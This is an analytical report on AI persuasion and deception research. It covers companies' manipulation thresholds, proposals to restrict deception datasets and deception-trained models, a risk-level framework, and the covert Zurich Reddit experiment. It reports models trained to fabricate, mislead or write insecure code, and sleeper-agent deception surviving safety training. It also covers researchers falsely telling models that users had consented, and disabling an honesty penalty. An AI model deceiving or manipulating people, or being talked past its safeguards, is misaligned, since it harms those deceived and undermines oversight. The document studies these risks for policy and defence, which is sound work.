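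The newest report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), again assesses harmful manipulation and includes testing by outsiders. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse covers cyberattacks and weapons but has no section on manipulation.

### OpenAI drops its persuasion category

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four main risks, and the company rated GPT-4o "medium" on it in 2024. One of the tests, MakeMePay, measured whether a model playing a con artist could talk another model into donating money.

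OpenAI removed the persuasion category in the version of 15 April 2025. It said the framework was now for severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria, which include that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, and its investigations of influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

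Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that downgrading deception was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. Google also considers manipulation a relatively slow harm, but it kept the threshold in its framework and asked for less demanding security. When OpenAI signed the EU code three months after the downgrade, it took on a duty to assess manipulation that its own framework no longer contained.

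Ten days after the change, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. The old category would probably not have prevented this, because it measured how well a model could persuade on request, not whether it flattered people unasked.

Having a threshold doesn't make a company's models more reluctant to manipulate. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to argue for things such as joining extremist groups. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly any persuasion request, without a jailbreak. Google's threshold concerns how much harm a model's persuasion could do, so a model can agree to argue for almost anything and still stay below it.

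Anthropic has never set a persuasion threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 acknowledged the risk but called the capability too poorly understood to include. The rewritten policy of February 2026 focuses on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Anthropic deals with manipulation mainly through the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave and is used in training them. The constitution says Claude should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses.

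## Whether deception data and deception-trained models should be restricted

The EU's AI Act exempts most research, and the thresholds that AI companies set apply only to their own models. Researchers who train a model to deceive therefore mostly decide for themselves what to publish. They may have records of which messages fooled whom, a reward model built from those records, the trained model's weights, and the training method. Each of these would help a malicious user in a different way.

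### Records, reward models, weights and methods

| Item | What a misuser gains | How hard it is to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Records of people's reactions | Material for a reward model and, if the records include names, a list of people who are easy to fool | Hard without access to many people |
| Reward model | A way to pick the most effective of several messages from any language model | Easy with the records, hard without them |
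| Trained weights | A persuader that is ready to use | Cheap if the training data is public |
| Training method | Instructions, which still require people or simulated targets | Easy, because much of it is already public |

Records of how people responded to deception attempts are usually the scarcest thing needed to train a deceptive model. The conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study took thousands of hours of people's time. But criminals who already send phishing emails can record which ones people click on, so withholding records mostly hinders newcomers.

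A reward model needs about as much protection as the records it was trained on. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model made a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A researcher who checks only for names and other personal details before releasing a reward model could also mistake it for harmless.

Withholding weights achieves little when anyone can repeat the training. Dalmiere and colleagues describe their training as computationally accessible. They used public data and LoRA, a method that trains a set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Weights trained on private records of people's reactions would be much harder to reproduce.

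The training method is the hardest thing to restrict. The reward that Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutors fits on one line, and Moore and colleagues have published the code for a simulated target that anyone can try to persuade. A ban on deception training would also be hard to word so that it excludes ordinary training on users' approval.

### The Deception Research Levels

In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule propose restricting deceptive AI systems according to their risk. Their Deception Research Levels are modeled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle germs. A system's level depends on what it could do, whatever its builders intended, just as a dangerous virus needs the same containment whether a scientist wants to make a vaccine or a weapon.

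An evaluator first checks that the system meets Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of deception. The evaluator then imagines someone misusing it without safeguards, and scores it from 1 to 4 on five dimensions:

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles violated | None, or barely | One or two, partly | Several | All five |
| Severity | Inconvenience | Recoverable harm | Significant, possibly lasting harm | Critical or cascading harm |
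| Reversibility | Immediate | With effort | Difficult | Impossible |
| Scale | One person | Up to a small group | A community or platform | Society or many platforms |
| Vulnerability | No targeting | General public, limited setting | May affect vulnerable people | Exploits vulnerable people |

The five principles are doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice, and explicability, which means that people can understand a system and hold someone accountable for it. The highest score on any dimension sets the level, so that a low average can't hide one serious danger. Each level keeps the safeguards of the levels below and adds its own:

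1. **Minimal risk.** Researchers obtain ethics approval, get consent where people take part, document the deception and disclose it.
2. **Moderate risk.** They keep the code in a separate repository that logs access, publish the technical details only in outline, and discuss possible misuse.
3. **High risk.** They develop ways to detect and counter the deception alongside the system itself, and publish these defences with it. They also register the project, name a responsible person, monitor the system, prepare a way to shut it down, and get an outside review before publication.
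4. **Maximum risk.** They limit the full method to named, vetted people, notify a government body, and commission an independent security audit. They remove critical details from publications and watch for misuse afterwards.

The most demanding requirement is to develop detection from level 3 upwards. Starace and colleagues concede that researchers don't yet know how to do this, because standard safety training failed to remove the deception from sleeper agents. But only level 4 sets a minimum standard for how well the defences must work, so a team at level 3 could comply with a poor detector.

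Cicero, one of the paper's eight case studies, scores 2 on every dimension. The worst its deception did was make people lose a game, but its method of writing friendly messages and filtering out those that reveal hostile plans could be used in other conversations. The authors acknowledge that their framework would not have flagged Cicero in advance, because its designers weren't trying to build a deceptive system. An advertising model that learns from clicks to mislead people could escape early review for the same reason.

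Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. It scores 3 for ethical principles, 2 each for severity, reversibility and vulnerability, and 1 for scale. The average is 2, but the highest score determines the level, so the model is at level 3. It reaches that level only because of the ethical principles score, which counts violated principles rather than measuring harm. The model therefore faces stricter rules than Cicero, even though its severity score is the same and its scale score is lower.

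The authors scored all the cases themselves, so it isn't known whether other evaluators would agree with them. Adoption would be voluntary.

### Classifying a click-trained phishing simulator

Suppose a security firm trains a phishing simulator directly on employees' clicks. The simulator meets the definition of deception because its purpose is to make employees accept a false claim about who sent an email. My scores below are open to argument, but they follow the table and the paper's cases.

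- **Ethical principles: 3.** In a criminal's hands, the model would cause harm, undermine people's autonomy and hide who is responsible.
- **Severity: 3.** A stolen password can lead to fraud or shut down a company's systems.
- **Reversibility: 2.** Companies can reset passwords and sometimes recover payments. The authors gave a 2 to data leaks from insecure code on similar grounds.
- **Scale: 3.** The model could write to everyone in a large organisation.
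- **Vulnerability: 2.** The targets are ordinary employees. The score would rise to 3 if the model saw each person's past clicks and could single out those who are easily fooled.

The simulator is therefore at level 3. The harmless link keeps such a product outside the EU ban but doesn't affect the scores, which are based on assumed misuse. The firm would also have to build a detector, perhaps by training an email filter on the messages that got the most clicks.

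The simulator could move up to level 4, which covers mechanisms "designed or optimized to evade detection", because every phishing email is meant to escape detection by its reader. On that reading, most deceptive systems would belong at level 4. The phrase makes more sense for a model that also learns to get past spam filters or safety tests, but the framework would need a clearer definition, because the choice of reading determines whether the firm must notify a government.

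### The case for restriction

Misuse could be cheap and profitable. In Czybik and colleagues' study, 10.0% of recipients clicked on personalised phishing emails written by a small model, compared with 24.2% for those written by a researcher. If training the model on clicks closed that gap, a criminal who sent 100,000 emails would get 14,200 more clicks for little extra cost. No one has shown that it would, but the potential gain is large enough to attract people willing to try.

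Records and trained models could also hurt the people who are easiest to deceive. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to give harmful advice to a vulnerable 2% of users. A criminal could use a leaked log of phishing tests to find easy targets without any AI. In Hydari and colleagues' study, employees who had clicked on one test were about twice as likely as the others to click on the next, so emailing only past clickers could raise the criminal's success rate.

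A mistaken decision to withhold a dataset is also easier to reverse than a mistaken release, because researchers can't recall copies that strangers have already made.

### The case against restriction

Restrictions on deception data can't remove models' ability to deceive, because models can deceive without being trained to. Starace and colleagues cite research by Hagendorff in which advanced language models could induce false beliefs, while earlier and less capable ones could not. Costello and colleagues used only instructions to get commercial models to promote conspiracy theories successfully.

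Training can still make models more deceptive than they already are. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors went from about one fabrication per trial to more than six. Existing deception is a good reason to study the problem, but it does little to justify releasing every model trained to deceive. Starace and colleagues oppose banning the research, but they too would limit publication at level 4.

A stronger objection to restriction is that defenders need realistic examples. Wen and colleagues found that a type of probe that worked almost perfectly on sleeper agents did little better than guessing on models trained for approval. If defenders can study only artificial deception, their detectors may miss real deception.

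However, defensive and offensive uses can be hard to separate. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) uses Anthropic's 3,939 public records to predict how strongly a reader will agree with a claim after reading an argument. Such a predictor could help a platform find unusually persuasive propaganda, but it could also be used as a reward model to train a model to write it.

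Ordinary records of clicks and likes are also common. Dalmiere and colleagues describe a project by Singh and colleagues that extracted 1.57 million pairs of tweets from a set of 180 million promotional tweets. The tweets in each pair came from the same author at about the same time and had similar content, but one got many more likes. It would be hard to write a rule about "deception data" that covers such a collection, because a log of likes doesn't show whether the messages are true or false.

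### From games to fraud

Starace and colleagues argue that deception in games needs oversight because methods for building false trust in a game are "directly transferable" to more harmful settings, such as fraud and identity theft. They cite a review that Starace led, which covered 18 papers and found that low-stakes and high-stakes applications share training methods and objectives. That finding is reasonable evidence that a criminal could reuse a method, but not that a model trained on a game would be good at fraud.

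Experiments on trained models give mixed results on whether deceptive skills and habits carry over to new targets and tasks. The hidden players trained by He and colleagues improved against a familiar opponent but not against a new one, though the same model became more evasive as an assistant. The models that Wei and colleagues trained as prosecutors also invented facts when selling houses. Liu and colleagues' persuader, which wasn't trained on a game, succeeded against unfamiliar models. None of these experiments tested fraud against people.

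Starace and Soule's deceptive game character changed its targets' behaviour by 7.3 percentage points on average, but those targets were also language models. Misdirection made up 95.8% of its deception and fabrication the rest, so a safeguard that only checks facts would miss nearly all of it.

The paper's classifications are more cautious than the claim about direct transfer. The authors put this character and a Werewolf agent at level 2 because the process could transfer, even though the trained system could not without substantial changes. That supports lighter restrictions on the weights of game-playing models than on weights trained on people's reactions.

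### Consent and the Zurich experiment

Rewarding a model for fooling people creates a problem with consent, because people who know exactly what to expect are harder to fool. Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided this problem by experimenting on users of r/ChangeMyView without telling them. On this Reddit forum, users invite others to challenge their opinions and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind.

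*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, reports that AI-powered accounts replied to 1,061 posts from November 2024 to March 2025. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament. One version also inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. Another used GPT-4o fine-tuned on older comments that had earned deltas.

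| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 2.7% |
| AI, fine-tuned on successful comments | 9.0% |
| AI, no personal details | 16.8% |
| AI, with personal details | 18.0% |

These rates cover only 478 posts because the team excluded posts that were later deleted, and including them might have changed the results. The fine-tuned version also relied on GPT-4o alone, while the others combined three models. Still, its poor result suggests that public examples of successful arguments are not an easy substitute for private records of how people reacted. This weakens the argument that restrictions are pointless because similar data is widely available.

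The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher checked every comment before it went online. But the forum's moderators told reporters that they learned of the study only after it had ended. According to iAfrica, the researchers falsely told the models that users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. A model has no way to check such a claim, so its safeguards can't replace real consent.

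The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 AI comments. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reported that Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university said that the team would not publish the results and that its ethics committee would coordinate with online communities before future studies. It stood by its approval of the experiment, though the lead researcher received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

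### When employees' emails and clicks become training data

Prior notice doesn't settle every question of consent. In *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research*, Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues (2025) examine an imaginary university that tells its staff about a phishing campaign, sends them harmless test emails, and keeps only anonymous statistics. They judge this ethical by its consequences, the rules it follows, and the standards of professional conduct.

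The university then trains a language model on the staff's emails, uses it to write personalised phishing messages, and copies its real website to see who will log in. Ruohonen and colleagues still approve of the consequences, since the campaign improves security, but not of the conduct, because the staff had not agreed to this use of their emails. They believe the university could have fixed the problem fairly easily, for instance by asking for informed consent.

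The scenario doesn't cover whether employees have consented to a model being trained on their clicks. Anonymous records protect them from blame, but the training would still teach the model how to fool people like them. Someone who accepts a test of their own awareness hasn't necessarily agreed to help build a better phishing model.

### Partial disclosure and withdrawal

Several studies have used compromises between full disclosure and secrecy. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes a study in which researchers first told participants only that it was about their experience with a chatbot. Afterwards, the researchers explained its full purpose and let people withdraw their data. Shi and colleagues warned participants that some chatbot replies might be manipulative and let them skip any scenario, though no one did.

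*Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) advises researchers to get explicit ethics approval whenever they conceal the use of a language model. Dalmiere and colleagues obtained consent and debriefed their participants, but did not get ethics board review, on the grounds that their study used only questionnaires and involved no intervention. This reasoning is hard to accept, because the study measured how people's opinions were changed by persuasive texts, some of them written by a model trained on conspiracy pages.

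Withdrawal also has to come before training, because deleting someone's record later doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Researchers could debrief people, wait for a fixed period, and train only on the records that remain. This wouldn't work for a system that updates after every click.

The design that is most open with participants does not measure how they really react. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants knew they were judging AI-written phishing messages, which they saw only in a survey. The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% for messages that mentioned only their workplace to 43.0% for the most personalised ones. No one was deceived, but stated intentions to click are a weaker training signal than actual clicks.

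### What researchers release and withhold

The *Engineered Persuasion* team plans to release its analysis code and anonymised ratings once the paper is published, but not the raw messages, participants' details or any tools for sending phishing emails. They wanted to help defenders without making real attacks easier. They also printed a prompt with placeholders for the personal details instead of a ready-to-use one. The placeholders protect the participants, but they would hardly slow down an attacker who has a target's details.

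Other teams have made different choices about what to release. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) withholds any models with a high risk of misuse but releases its datasets, which its authors consider too narrow to be dangerous. *Power of Words* (2025), a study of how chatbots draw out private information, shared none of its data and let participants request deletion. Moore and colleagues released all their data and code.

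The case for restriction is strongest for records that identify people and for reward models or weights trained on real reactions, because these are hard to rebuild and a criminal could use them immediately. Vetted access suits them better than a complete ban, because defenders could still use them. The owner of a reward model could keep it on a private server and let approved researchers submit messages for scoring. The owner would need to limit requests, since anyone who collected enough scores could train a copy.

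Deleting logs reduces the damage from a later leak, as long as no copies remain. The *Engineered Persuasion* team plans to delete its restricted records by 31 May 2028. The paper also warns that OpenAI, whose model wrote the messages, may have kept the inputs and outputs for up to 30 days. A deletion plan therefore has to cover copies held by suppliers and any reward model trained on the records.

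Honesty penalties can help a well-meaning developer avoid training a deceptive model by accident, but they won't stop someone who wants one. Wei and colleagues published their code and findings to support safer persuasive systems, and their penalty cut misaligned tactics by more than half. But anyone who runs the code can turn the penalty off by changing its weight from 0.3 to zero. A penalty also can't make a phishing simulator honest, because the simulator's messages have to be false.
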